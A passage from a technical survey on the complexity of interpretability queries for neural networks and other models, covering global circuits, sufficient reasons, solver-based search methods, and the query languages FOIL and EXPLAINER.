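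The reduction builds a network that evaluates the formula. It has one neuron for each variable, one for each negated variable, and two for each term. An extra neuron fires on every input only if the circuit keeps all the neurons for variables and negated variables, and no term can affect the output unless this neuron fires. A circuit can therefore use fewer neurons only by dropping terms. For a formula with v variables, k terms are enough exactly when the network has a global sufficient circuit of at most 3v + 2k + 2 neurons.

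The network in this proof outputs 1 on every input. So the query can be hard even when the network's function is known, because the query is about which parts of the network are enough to compute that function.

### The argument against a polynomial encoding

Adolfi and colleagues write that the SAT route is not possible for the global query. They don't spell out why, and the claim depends on an unproved assumption. The argument has six steps:

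1. The global query is Sigma-2-complete, so every problem in Sigma-2 has a polynomial-time reduction to it.
2. Suppose a polynomial-time program could turn every case of the query into one formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is "yes". Applying the reduction from step 1 and then this program would reduce every problem in Sigma-2 to SAT.
3. Any problem that reduces to SAT is in NP, with the satisfying assignment as the certificate. Sigma-2 would therefore lie inside NP.
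4. Sigma-2 contains coNP. A coNP problem has the form "for all responses a fast check succeeds", which is a Sigma-2 problem with nothing to choose.
5. coNP would therefore lie inside NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" turns each class into the other, so NP would also lie inside coNP, and the two would be equal.
6. Every "for all" in front of a fast check could then become a "there is" with a short certificate. In a Sigma-2 problem, this would leave two "there is" parts in a row, which merge into one. Repeating the step removes the alternations one at a time, so every level of the polynomial hierarchy would equal NP.

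The first step is a theorem, the second is the assumption being tested, and the rest follow from the definitions. Nobody has proved that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because all the levels coincide if P = NP. We can therefore conclude only that no polynomial encoding exists unless the hierarchy collapses.

The conclusion is about how long the translation takes. A short formula with the right answer always exists, since (x1) is satisfiable and (x1) AND (NOT x1) is not. But choosing the right one requires solving the case first.

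The argument also applies only to a translation that handles every case. Some cases are still easy, such as networks with five binary features or with so few hidden neurons that a program can check every circuit separately. For the three-neuron network, eight checks are enough. The argument doesn't rule out formulas of exponential size or algorithms that call a solver many times. Such an algorithm may need exponentially many calls in the worst case but only a few on a particular network.

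### Ablation, clamping and robustness on all inputs

Global ablation is the problem of deciding whether removing some set of at most k neurons changes the output on every input. Adolfi and colleagues list it, like global clamping and patching, only as NP-hard and in Sigma-2. These bounds don't rule out a polynomial SAT encoding, since every NP-complete problem is also NP-hard and in Sigma-2.

For ablation, a short reduction can fill the gap. Steps 5 and 6 above need only coNP, so showing that the query is coNP-hard is enough. The reduction starts with a formula that is an "or" of terms and builds a network that evaluates it. The network has a neuron for each literal, a neuron for each term, and a last hidden neuron, g, that adds up the terms and is the only neuron that drives the output. The query is then whether removing at most one neuron changes the output on every input.

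If the formula is always true, the answer is "yes" because removing g changes every output from 1 to 0. If the formula is false on some input, the answer is "no". Removing a hidden neuron can only lower the later sums, so the output on that input stays 0. Removing an input neuron is the same as setting that feature to 0, which changes nothing on inputs where it is already 0. Adolfi and colleagues also require that some path from the inputs to the output remain, which an extra neuron that never fires can provide.

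Deciding whether such a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so global ablation is coNP-hard. Clamping a neuron to 0 has the same effect as removing it, so global clamping is coNP-hard too. Unless NP = coNP, the paper's remark that ablation and clamping are NP-complete can apply only to the local versions. This reduction doesn't cover patching.

The global robustness query is different because it requires the output to stay the same for every allowed removal and on every input. These are both "for all" conditions, so they merge, and the query is in coNP, whereas Adolfi and colleagues place it in the class of complements of Sigma-2 problems. A SAT solver can use a single formula of polynomial size to search for a removal and an input that together change the output. For the three-neuron network and single removals, the solver would return h3 and (1,0).

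Adolfi and colleagues also write that this query is tractable, even globally, if the given set of neurons is small, but their table lists that result only if the number of input features is small too. The condition on input features is necessary unless P = NP, because even for a set with one neuron, a program has to decide whether that neuron ever affects the output. If the neuron carries the value of a CNF formula to the output, it affects the output exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

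### Testing on a dataset

The simplest way to bring the problem back into NP is to test the circuit on a finite list of inputs. Adolfi and colleagues still count such a circuit as local. The encoding needs one copy of the formula per input, so the example network needs about 48 million clauses for 30 images and almost 100 billion for the 60,000 training images of MNIST.

A circuit that passes the test on every input in a list may still be wrong on other inputs. If the list for the three-neuron network leaves out (1,0), the circuit with only h2 passes, and a person would wrongly conclude that the network ignores x2.

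Adolfi and colleagues connect this to "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified account of a model matches it on a test set but not more broadly. They write in one place that the difference in complexity between the local and global queries partly explains these illusions, and in another that this difference and quasi-minimality together explain them. They reason that current heuristics run in polynomial time and so can't be expected to find global circuits. They cite experiments by others but report none of their own on this link.

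The illusion in the h2 example arises because the test left out an input, not because the global query is hard. The example has only four inputs, so anyone can solve the query by hand. To expose an illusion, one needs only an input on which the given circuit fails. Finding such an input is a problem in NP, which a solver can attempt with one formula. Sigma-2 is relevant only when someone searches for the smallest global circuit.

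The experiments by Hadad and colleagues also suggest that the problem lies in the tests. Most of the circuits they selected using samples failed on inputs close to those samples. The search was not too hard, because a version with a verifier found valid circuits of similar size in under an hour on average. Complexity does help explain why researchers can't simply demand global guarantees for large models, since even checking whether a given circuit meets such a guarantee is coNP-hard.

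The share of circuits that count as illusions also depends on how closely a circuit has to match. For MNIST, Hadad and colleagues first allowed the score of the correct class to differ by at most 2, and 19% of the sampled circuits met this condition throughout the region. When they required only that the correct class keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% met the condition.

### Guarantees over small regions

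Unlike a test on a dataset, a guarantee for a region covers infinitely many inputs, but it still leaves out most of them. Hadad and colleagues take three images of the same class and include every image that differs from one of them by at most ε in every pixel. For MNIST with ε = 0.01 and pixel values between 0 and 1, these images fill less than 10^−1331 of the volume of all possible images. Most of the rest is noise that no user would submit, so the guarantee can still be useful, but a circuit for one region may fail on other ordinary digits.

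Checking a circuit uses two copies of the network, the original and one with the removed components fixed at 0. Both receive the same input, and the verifier α,β-CROWN tries to prove that their outputs differ by no more than the tolerance for every input in the region. This check is the real-valued counterpart of the formula that checks a proposed circuit. The deletion algorithm runs one such check per component, so it never has to search over circuits and inputs together.

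The networks are small. The MNIST network has hidden layers of 13 and 11 neurons and 10 output neurons, for a total of 34, although the paper gives 31. The TaxiNet network has 8 filters, the GTSRB network has 48 and the CIFAR-10 network has 72. The table shows how the results change as the region grows.

| Network | ε | Sampled circuits that hold in the region | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
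| MNIST | 0.005 | 46% | 14.5 | 677 s |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 19% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 0% | 28.8 | 1,700 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.001 | 62% | 6.1 | 202 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 10% | 6.8 | 180 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 2% | 7.9 | 271 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | 74% | 18.0 | 2,104 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 47% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |

For the largest regions, the verified circuits for MNIST and TaxiNet contain most or nearly all of the network. In MNIST, the tolerance applies only to the score of the correct class, so the other nine output neurons never matter and no circuit needs more than 25 neurons. The circuits average 28.8 neurons, so the algorithm kept neurons that it could have removed. The MNIST result is therefore not evidence that guarantees for larger regions require nearly every component.

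This is probably because the checks ran out of time. Hadad and colleagues limited the main search in each check to 45 seconds, and 1,700 seconds for 34 neurons is 50 seconds per neuron. If so, a region with ε = 0.05 was too large for the verifier on a network with 24 hidden neurons.

A second experiment kept the images fixed and varied what replaces the removed components. A circuit had to remain sufficient when the removed components took any values that they take somewhere in the region, instead of always outputting 0. The verified circuits had on average 17 neurons for MNIST, 34 of the 48 filters for GTSRB, 66 of the 72 for CIFAR-10 and 5 of the 8 for TaxiNet. Each took between 3 and 90 minutes to compute. Of the circuits found by replacing removed components with 0 or with an average, between 33% and 63% met the same condition.

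### Global queries about features

Asking about all inputs isn't always harder than asking about one. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compared the two kinds of query for sets of input features and found that which one is harder depends on the type of model.

A set of features is globally sufficient if any two inputs that agree on those features get the same output. For the loan model, the smallest such set contains all three features, because each decides the outcome for some applicant. For example, the house matters for an applicant with an income and no guarantor.

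If every combination of feature values is possible, a model has only one smallest globally sufficient set. The preprint *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the sets I and J are both sufficient, and two inputs agree on the features that I and J share. A third input takes the first input's values on I and the second input's values everywhere else. It agrees with the first input on I and with the second on J, so all three get the same output. The shared features are therefore sufficient, and repeating the argument leaves one smallest set. This set consists of the features that can each change the output on their own for at least one input.

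Because there is only one candidate set of features, the query no longer needs its "there is a set" part. To prove that k features are not enough, one can list k + 1 features and, for each, two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs. The query is therefore in coNP for any model that runs in polynomial time. Circuits may not be unique in this way. In the three-neuron network, h1 alone is sufficient, and so is the pair h2 and h3, which has no hidden neuron in common with the first circuit.

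| Are some k or fewer features sufficient? | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | P |
| Perceptron | P | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | Sigma-2-complete | coNP-complete |

For a decision tree, a program can compare every pair of leaves with different outputs. A feature matters if the paths to two such leaves disagree on that feature and no other.

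For a perceptron, the global query is harder than the local one because it can encode the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. Suppose three features have weights 6, 10 and 14 and a fourth has weight 1. If the threshold is 17, the fourth feature decides the output when the first two are 1 and the third is 0, since the first three then contribute 16. If the threshold is 19, the fourth feature never affects the output, because no combination of the other weights adds up to 18.

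The easier global query depends on every combination of feature values being possible. If the only applicants were (0,0,0) and (1,1,1), any one of the three features would predict the loan decision, so there would be three smallest sufficient sets. Simas proves that if a Boolean circuit defines which combinations can occur, finding a sufficient set within a size limit is Sigma-2-complete. Real features are rarely independent, so excluding impossible inputs may make the query harder again.

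Simas also measured how much the choice of inputs matters for one classifier of handwritten digits, which reads an image as 16 blocks with four possible values each. On 510 distinct test inputs, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction. Preserving every prediction on all 4^16 combinations, about 4.3 billion, required 15 blocks. Because the classifier is a decision tree, Simas could establish this by comparing its leaves instead of running it on every combination. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that shows why the block is needed.

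### Inputs of any length

If a transformer's input has no maximum length, there are infinitely many inputs, and even an exponential number of copies can't cover them. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) studies a related question, which is how long the training examples must be to guarantee that a learner is right on strings of every length. It covers transformers and C-RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers can compute. The paper proves that no computable function of the program's size gives a sufficient length in general, although strings of exponential length are enough for a restricted class of programs.

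The proof works because a computable bound would make it possible to decide whether two programs agree on all strings. Checking a global circuit is a similar problem, since it means deciding whether the circuit and the full model always agree. But a circuit is part of the model it is compared with, and the paper doesn't consider that special case, so it doesn't prove that checking circuits in transformers is undecidable.

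## Sigma-2 queries answered by repeated solver calls

Adolfi and colleagues consider SAT solving ruled out for global circuits because the query is Sigma-2-complete. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, neither a single polynomial-size formula nor a polynomial number of solver calls can answer such a query. But an algorithm can still call a solver as many times as a particular case requires. Researchers have built such algorithms to find a smallest sufficient reason and to decide whether a given feature occurs in any subset-minimal reason, both of which are also Sigma-2 queries.

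### Proposals and refutations

Counterexample-guided search answers a Sigma-2 query with two solvers. The proposer handles the "there is" part by finding a candidate choice, and the refuter handles the "for all" part by searching for a response that makes the check fail. Each response found adds a constraint on later candidates. The search ends when the refuter finds no such response, which means the candidate works, or when the proposer finds no remaining candidate, which means no choice works.

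Suppose we want a smallest circuit in the three-neuron network that is right on all four inputs. The proposer starts with no constraints and proposes a circuit with no hidden neurons. The refuter returns (1,1), on which the network outputs 1 and the empty circuit outputs 0. This adds the constraint (s1 OR s2). The proposer then proposes h2, and the refuter returns (1,0), on which h2 alone wrongly makes the output neuron fire. This adds (NOT s2 OR s3). The proposer next proposes h1, the only circuit with one hidden neuron that satisfies both constraints, and the refuter finds no input on which it is wrong. The search took three checks and needed no constraints for (0,0) or (0,1).

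For a larger network, each constraint is a copy of the single-input formula, but the search adds a copy only when an input refutes a proposed circuit. After 30 refutations, the proposer's formula for the network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs would be as large as the formula for a list of 30 images. The search is therefore practical only if a few dozen images are enough to rule out every smaller wrong circuit, which seems to be untested.

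### Smallest sufficient reasons as hitting sets

Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether an input has a sufficient reason with at most k values is Sigma-2-complete for multilayer perceptrons. Their proof builds on a 2001 paper by Christopher Umans about implicants. An implicant of a formula is an "and" of literals that makes the formula true whatever the other variables are. Umans proved that deciding whether a formula has an implicant with at most k literals is Sigma-2-complete. This result doesn't carry over directly, because an implicant can use any literals but a sufficient reason can use only the input's own values. Barceló and colleagues therefore start from a related problem in Umans's paper, the shortest implicant core.

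*Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) gives a direct proof for propositional formulas. The proof starts from the question of whether variables p1 to pn can be set so that a formula θ is true for all values of its other variables. Each p gets two features, p and p′. The model outputs 1 if every pair contains at least one 1 and either θ is true or some pair contains two 1s. Every feature of the input is 1. A sufficient reason must keep a value from each pair, so a reason with n values keeps exactly one from each. Keeping p means setting that variable to 1, and keeping p′ means setting it to 0. When the other feature in every pair is 0, the output is 1 only if θ is true. The reason is therefore sufficient exactly when this setting makes θ true for all values of the other variables.

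We can search for a smallest sufficient reason using contrastive sets, which are sets of features that can together change the output. Every sufficient reason includes a feature from each contrastive set, a fact the enumeration algorithm for decision lists relied on. Conversely, any set that includes a feature from each contrastive set is a sufficient reason. If a proposed reason fails, some completion of it has a different output, and the features on which that completion differs from the input form a contrastive set that shares no feature with the proposed reason. A smallest sufficient reason is therefore a smallest hitting set of the contrastive sets. Marques-Silva traces this duality to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems.

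There are usually too many contrastive sets to list in advance, so Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) collect them from refutations in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. They adapted a method from *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2016) for finding the smallest set of hypotheses that explains an observation. Proposals and checks alternate as in the enumeration for decision lists, but the search stops at the first sufficient proposal.

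The forest of three one-test trees approves an applicant who has at least two of a house, a guarantor and an income. For the input (1,1,1), the search can go as follows:

| Values proposed | Refuting applicant | New contrastive set |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,1) | house, guarantor |
| house | (1,0,0) | guarantor, income |
| guarantor | (0,1,0) | house, income |
| house, guarantor | none | none |

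After three refutations, no single feature hits all the known contrastive sets, so the proposer has to return two. The fourth check succeeds, so the smallest reason has two values. If the first refutation had been (0,0,0), its contrastive set would have contained all three features. That is a weaker constraint, so the search could have taken five checks. An algorithm can shrink each contrastive set before adding it, but this takes extra solver calls.

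Each refutation adds only one clause here, such as (k1 OR k2), where k1 means that the reason keeps the house and k2 means that it keeps the guarantor. The circuit search needed a copy of the network for each refutation, because a circuit's output on the refuting input depends on which neurons the circuit keeps. Here the model's output on the refuting completion is already known, so the clause only has to rule out the proposals that allow that completion.

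Even if it stops early, the search gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient reason. Every sufficient reason hits all the known contrastive sets, so none can be smaller than the current proposal. If the current proposal has 12 values and the deletion algorithm has found a reason with 15, the smallest reason has between 12 and 15.

### The number of solver calls

Each proposal and each check is an NP problem that a solver can attempt. The difficulty is the number of rounds. Finding a subset-minimal reason takes one check per feature, but Ignatiev and colleagues state that finding a smallest reason takes exponentially many checks in the worst case.

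A larger majority forest shows why. With 21 features and 21 one-test trees, an applicant who has every feature needs 11 values to guarantee a majority. The search must rule out every set of 10 values before it can return 11. Reversing the majority vote takes at least 11 changes, so each contrastive set leaves out at most 10 features and can rule out at most one set of 10. There are 352,716 sets of 10, so the search needs at least that many refutations. For 31 trees, it needs more than 300 million.

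A person can find the answer by counting. This forest is also a perceptron, and Barceló and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for perceptrons. The search can therefore take exponentially many rounds even on an easy query. It needs far fewer rounds when a few features can change the output alone or in small groups, because a small contrastive set rules out many proposals at once.

### Smallest reasons for networks and formulas

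Ignatiev and colleagues encode a ReLU network for a MILP or SMT solver and use the solver as the refuter. This also works for real-valued features. There may be infinitely many completions, but each constraint records only which features changed, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of feature sets. Still, they describe subset-minimal reasons as more relevant in practice because finding smallest ones runs into performance problems.

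Jaakkola and colleagues ask whether explanations could be shorter if any propositional formula were allowed instead of only a set of values. A formula explains an output of 1 if it is true for the input and the output is 1 whenever the formula is true. They prove that one of the shortest such formulas is always equivalent to an "and" of some of the input's values. Allowing other formulas doesn't make the explanation shorter, except by writing several negations as one.

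They also show that the difficulty can depend on which output needs explaining. If the model is a CNF formula, the query is coNP-hard for the output 0 but only NP-complete for the output 1, because a program can separately check whether each clause is always true.

Their implementation uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can express problems up to Sigma-2. They tested it on formulas for two puzzles, not on trained models. The first puzzle is to place n queens on a board so that none attacks another, and the second is to choose vertices of a graph so that every other vertex has a chosen neighbour. They computed smallest explanations for valid choices of vertices on graphs with 100 to 550 vertices, and for invalid choices on graphs with only 10 to 50. They also explained invalid queen placements on boards of size 8 to 24, where the explanation was one misplaced queen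 or two queens attacking each other. Running times tended to grow exponentially, even though the explanations for the queens were short.

### Feature relevancy

A feature is relevant to an output if it occurs in at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason. For the loan applicant (0,1,1), the only subset-minimal reason is the guarantor and the income, so the house is irrelevant. For the refused applicant (0,0,0), all three features are relevant, because the missing income is one subset-minimal reason and the missing house and guarantor together are another. Without the restriction to subset-minimal reasons, every feature would be relevant, because the whole input is always a sufficient reason.

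*Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification* (Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that this query is Sigma-2-complete for several types of model and proposes an algorithm for it. One motivation is to check explanations for sensitive features, such as age or gender, that regulations may forbid them to include.

Testing whether a proposed reason is sufficient and then trying each removal separately can take m + 1 checks for m features. Huang and colleagues show that two checks are enough to establish that a feature t belongs to some subset-minimal reason. The first checks that a set containing t is sufficient, and the second checks that the set is insufficient without t. If both hold, every subset-minimal reason inside the set contains t. A reason without t would stay sufficient after adding the set's other values except t, which contradicts the second condition.

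The proposer therefore suggests sets that contain t, and the algorithm handles each one as follows:

1. If the set is insufficient, all its subsets are too. A new clause requires later proposals to include at least one feature that this set left out.
2. If the set is sufficient even without t, so is every larger set. A new clause requires later proposals to leave out at least one of this set's other features.
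3. If the set is sufficient only with t, the answer is "yes".

If the proposer runs out of sets, the answer is "no". To check whether the house is relevant for (0,1,1), the proposer might first try the house alone, then the house with the guarantor, and then the house with the income, none of which is sufficient. The fourth proposal, all three values, is sufficient, but so are the guarantor and the income without the house. The clauses now exclude every set, so the answer is "no". Checking the guarantor for (0,0,0) can take only two proposals. The missing guarantor alone is insufficient. The missing house and guarantor together are sufficient, and the missing house alone is not, so the answer is "yes".

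Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on random forests with 100 trees, trained on 18 datasets. They used up to 200 inputs per dataset and chose a random feature for each input. The experiments ran on a laptop, and no query reached the limit of 1,200 seconds. The table shows their averages for six of the datasets. The number of rounds is the number of sets that the proposer generated.

| Dataset | Features | Clauses | "Yes" answers | Time, "yes" | Time, "no" | Rounds, "yes" | Rounds, "no" |
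|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| appendicitis | 7 | 8,736 | 97% | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 4 | 20 |
| vowel | 13 | 88,700 | 98% | 4.1 s | 5.7 s | 19 | 56 |
| twonorm | 20 | 24,904 | 94% | 0.3 s | 10.6 s | 25 | 2,606 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 12,594 | 98% | 6.4 s | 0.6 s | 1,272 | 232 |
| kr vs kp | 36 | 8,102 | 71% | 0.6 s | 20.5 s | 285 | 11,261 |
| texture | 40 | 47,325 | 97% | 6.9 s | 62.0 s | 210 | 5,522 |

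A "no" usually takes longer because the clauses have to exclude every possible set. For the kr vs kp data, which describes chess endgames, more than 34 billion sets contain a given feature, but about 11,000 rounds excluded them all. So a Sigma-2-complete query can be practical on forests of ordinary size. The times also depend on more than formula size, since the vowel forest has by far the most clauses in the table but was among the faster ones to give a "no".

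The high share of "yes" answers suggests a limit on what the query can show about bias. On 11 of the 18 datasets, at least 86% of the randomly chosen features were relevant, so a "yes" for a sensitive feature is weak evidence that the model relies on it more than on other features. A "no" is more informative, because it means that no subset-minimal reason uses the feature and, by the duality above, no subset-minimal contrastive set does either.

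### Solvers for quantified formulas

A quantified Boolean formula (QBF) allows "there is" and "for all" in front of its variables, so one QBF of polynomial size can express a Sigma-2 query. A QBF solver can take this formula directly, and any repeated calls happen inside the solver.

Huang and colleagues encoded feature relevancy this way too. Their formula contains two copies of the forest, one to test whether the proposed set is sufficient and the other to test whether it becomes insufficient without t. The variables for the gates and votes depend on the completion, so the formula introduces them with another "there is" after the "for all".

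Huang and colleagues ran two QBF solvers, DepQBF and CAQE, on forests of at most 30 trees from nine smaller datasets. The formulas had between 1,851 and 12,376 clauses. When CAQE solved a query, it took between 0.16 and 37 seconds on average, depending on the dataset and the answer. DepQBF took between 0.02 and 67 seconds where it succeeded, and the paper reports that it solved no query on one dataset. Counterexample-guided search never averaged more than 0.05 seconds. They describe this search as at least ten times faster on every dataset, but on four of the nine, DepQBF took less than ten times as long to reach a "yes" answer.

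The gap was much larger on the forests with 100 trees. Each QBF solver had five hours per dataset and 1,200 seconds per query. Over all 18 datasets, DepQBF solved 61 of the 323 queries it attempted, and CAQE solved 245 of 489. Some of the solved queries were trivial because the forest never tested the feature in question. For one further dataset, the paper's discussion reverses the numbers of solved and unsolved queries given in the table's caption, and only the caption's version fits the five-hour limit.

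For comparison, the best sequential solver in the 2025 SAT Competition solved 82% of its formulas within 5,000 seconds. The two results are not directly comparable because the formulas and time limits differ. The formula sizes also suggest a gap between SAT and QBF solvers: SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with tens of millions of clauses, while DepQBF struggled with QBFs of about 5,000 clauses. However, the pigeonhole formulas show that even a small formula can be too hard for a SAT solver. DepQBF and CAQE date from 2017 and 2015, so newer QBF solvers may do better.

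Counterexample-guided search probably has an advantage over a general QBF solver because one failed proposal rules out all its subsets or all its supersets. The general solver receives only the clauses and has to derive such patterns from them.

### Fixed-parameter reductions to SAT

The exponential number of copies in a direct translation can be acceptable if it depends only on a small part of the input. A fixed-parameter reduction to SAT takes time f(k)·n^c, where n is the size of the input and k is a chosen parameter. The function f may grow exponentially, but the exponent c must not depend on k. *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* (de Haan and Szeider, 2013) develops a theory of which problems have such reductions.

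Bounded model checking, which looks for errors in hardware and software, is a practical example of restricting a problem so that it reduces to SAT. The general model-checking problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. If the user limits the length of the error trace, the search can be written as a propositional formula, and companies use this method on an industrial scale.

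To find a global circuit for a network with ten binary input features, the translation makes one copy of the single-input formula for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. With 10,000 clauses per copy, the whole formula has about 10 million clauses, which is within the range solvers usually handle. With 1.6 million clauses per copy, as in the network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, it has about 1.6 billion. Only the smaller formula is practical, even though both translations are fixed-parameter reductions.

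The "there is" part of the query can also be the one with few possibilities. If a user allows only ten components of a network to be removed, there are 1,024 possible circuits. For each circuit, one formula searches for an input on which it is wrong. The query's answer is "no" exactly when all 1,024 formulas are satisfiable. Joining them with "and", using separate variables in each, gives a single formula that is unsatisfiable when the answer is "yes". De Haan and Szeider use this construction for answer set programs, although their proof joins the formulas with "or". That must be a mistake, because it would test only whether some candidate fails. In practice, it is easier to solve the formulas separately and stop at the first unsatisfiable one.

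A limit on the size of an explanation doesn't have the same effect. An image with 784 pixels has about 80 million sets of three pixels and more than 10^22 sets of ten. The number of sets grows roughly like n^k, so the exponent depends on k. De Haan and Szeider consider reductions with such an exponent impractical for k above about 3. They define a complexity class for problems in which the choice has size k and the responses are unrestricted, and they treat hardness for this class as evidence that a problem has no fixed-parameter reduction to SAT. The query about a sufficient reason with at most k values belongs to the class, but that doesn't show it is hard for the class.

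Whether a model has a useful parameter depends on the query. If a model has only ten binary features, finding a smallest sufficient reason doesn't need a reduction, because a program can run the model on all 1,024 inputs and compare the possible feature sets. Having so few features is more useful for reducing a circuit query, because the network may still have hundreds of neurons to choose from.

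For a ReLU network with real-valued features, the parameter can be the number of ReLUs. With ten ReLUs, a program can check a proposed sufficient reason by solving at most 1,024 linear programs for each rival class, however many features there are. This check replaces the "for all" part of the query and takes time exponential only in the number of ReLUs. The remaining search for a small set has a fixed-parameter reduction to SAT, but most networks have far too many ReLUs for this approach to be practical.

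The number of trees in a forest is less useful, because T trees with L leaves each have L^T combinations of leaves to check.

Knowing a model's structure can also make the "for all" part easy. Simas notes that, given a decomposition of the model or a proof of its symmetries, a program can sometimes check in polynomial time which inputs matter, though finding and validating that structure takes additional work.

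## Query languages whose questions can be sent to a SAT solver

Every query so far has needed its own complexity proof and encoding. A user with a slightly different question, such as whether two refused applicants share a sufficient reason, would need a new proof and a new encoding. Databases avoid this problem with query languages such as SQL, where the user describes the result and a program works out how to compute it. Researchers have designed similar languages for questions about models, in which the form of a question limits how many solver calls it needs.

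### FOIL

*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) introduces FOIL, short for first-order interpretability logic. Its variables stand for partial inputs, and "there is" and "for all" range over all of them, including full inputs. Each feature can be 0, 1 or open, so a model with n features has 3^n partial inputs. The loan model x3 AND (x1 OR x2) has 27. FOIL has two predicates:

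- Pos(x) is true if x is a full input and the model's output for it is 1.
- x ⊆ y is true if y contains every value that x fixes. For example, (1,?,?) ⊆ (1,?,1).

To ask whether the model ever approves an applicant without a house, a user writes "there is x such that Pos(x) AND (0,?,?) ⊆ x". The answer is "yes" because the model approves (0,1,1).

A sufficient reason takes two steps. The first defines Full(x), which is true if x has no open features. In FOIL, this means that every y with x ⊆ y also satisfies y ⊆ x. The second step defines when y is a sufficient reason for x:

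SR(x, y) = Full(x) AND y ⊆ x AND for all z: if y ⊆ z and Full(z), then Pos(z) exactly when Pos(x)

For x = (1,1,1) and y = (1,?,1), z only has to range over two full inputs, (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). The model approves both, so SR(x, y) is true. A subset-minimal reason must also satisfy "for all z: if z ⊆ y and SR(x, z), then z = y".

Users can also write queries about bias. A decision is biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or age, would reverse it. If the guarantor were a protected feature, the approval of (0,1,1) would be biased, because the model refuses (0,0,1).

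How hard a query is to answer depends on the type of model. "There is x such that Pos(x)" is the SAT problem if the model is a CNF formula, but it is easy to answer for a decision tree. Work on these languages measures this difficulty by data complexity, which treats the query as fixed and counts only the model and the given partial inputs as the input. This suits explanations because people ask the same short question about many models, but the measure ignores any factor that depends only on the query, however large.

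### Two limits of FOIL

FOIL can express a subset-minimal sufficient reason, but *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) proves that no FOIL query defines a smallest one, even when the models are restricted to decision trees.

Suppose a model's features are split into two blocks, and the model outputs 1 if all the features in at least one block are 1. If every feature of the input is 1, the two blocks are the only subset-minimal reasons. The second block is a smallest reason if the blocks have equal size, but not if it has one more feature than the first. A query for the smallest reason would therefore have to detect a difference of one feature between blocks of any size.

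FOIL can't do this for large blocks. Each quantifier introduces one partial input, which splits a group of features into at most three parts: those it sets to 0, those it sets to 1 and those it leaves open. A query with k nested quantifiers can't distinguish two blocks that each have at least 3^k features. The paper's proof uses blocks of 2^k and 2^k + 1 features, but the lemma it relies on requires at least 3^k. The argument works with blocks that large.

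FOIL's other limit is complexity. Every fixed FOIL query lies at some level of the polynomial hierarchy, because it alternates between "there is" and "for all" a fixed number of times. But Arenas and colleagues prove that for every level there is a fixed query that is hard for that level, even on decision trees.

Many questions about trees are easy, but a tree can represent a CNF formula if the query has one extra "for all". For example, the tree for (x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x1 OR x3) has an added feature s. It tests s first, then evaluates the first clause if s is 0 and the second if s is 1. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some setting of x1, x2 and x3 makes the tree output 1 for both values of s. Formulas with more clauses need more features like s. Adding further quantifier alternations over the other features then takes the query up the hierarchy.

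### The three layers of EXPLAINER

EXPLAINER adds what FOIL lacks and restricts how queries can combine quantifiers. It has four predicates. The predicate ⊆ means the same as before, and x ≼ y is true if x fixes at most as many features as y. AllPos(x) is true if the model outputs 1 on all completions of x, and AllNeg(x) is true if it outputs 0 on all of them. On a full input, AllPos is the same as Pos. A sufficient reason for x is now a partial input y ⊆ x such that AllPos(y) holds if the model outputs 1 on x, and AllNeg(y) holds if it outputs 0.

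Queries in the first layer, the atomic layer, can use ⊆ and ≼ with any quantifiers, but can't mention the model. A program can evaluate each of them in polynomial time because the order of the features doesn't matter, only how often each combination of values occurs. For x = (1,1,1) and y = (1,?,1), the combination "1 in x, 1 in y" occurs twice and "1 in x, open in y" occurs once. For k partial inputs there are 3^k combinations, which is a fixed number for a fixed query. Arenas and colleagues translate the query into a statement about these counts that uses only addition and comparison. A classical result by Mojżesz Presburger lets them remove all the quantifiers from this statement, so a program then only has to insert the counts.

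The second layer, the quantified layer, adds AllPos and AllNeg. A query can combine these with atomic queries using AND, OR and NOT, and then put "there is x" in front. The only "for all" it can use is "for all x that fix exactly one feature", and it can't negate anything that already contains a quantifier from this layer.

If AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time to check, every query in this layer is in NP, so one solver call is enough to answer it. The certificate lists the partial inputs that the "there is" parts require. Only 2n partial inputs fix exactly one feature, or 1,568 for an image with 784 pixels, so the checker can check them all.

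The third layer, full EXPLAINER, allows AND, OR and NOT between queries from the second layer. A user can now write "for all z" by negating "there is z", but can't put an unrestricted "there is" in front of an unrestricted "for all", or the reverse. Each query is a fixed combination of NP problems, and the classes of such combinations form the Boolean hierarchy. Its first level is NP, the second (DP) adds a coNP condition, the third allows a further NP condition as an alternative, and so on. Arenas and colleagues prove that for each level, some EXPLAINER query is hard for that level on decision trees. So no single number of solver calls is known to be enough for every query in the language, but each query needs only a fixed number, however large the model is.

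### From a query to solver calls

With ≺ for "fixes fewer features than", the query for a smallest sufficient reason is

Smallest(x, y) = SR(x, y) AND NOT (there is z: z ≺ y AND SR(x, z))

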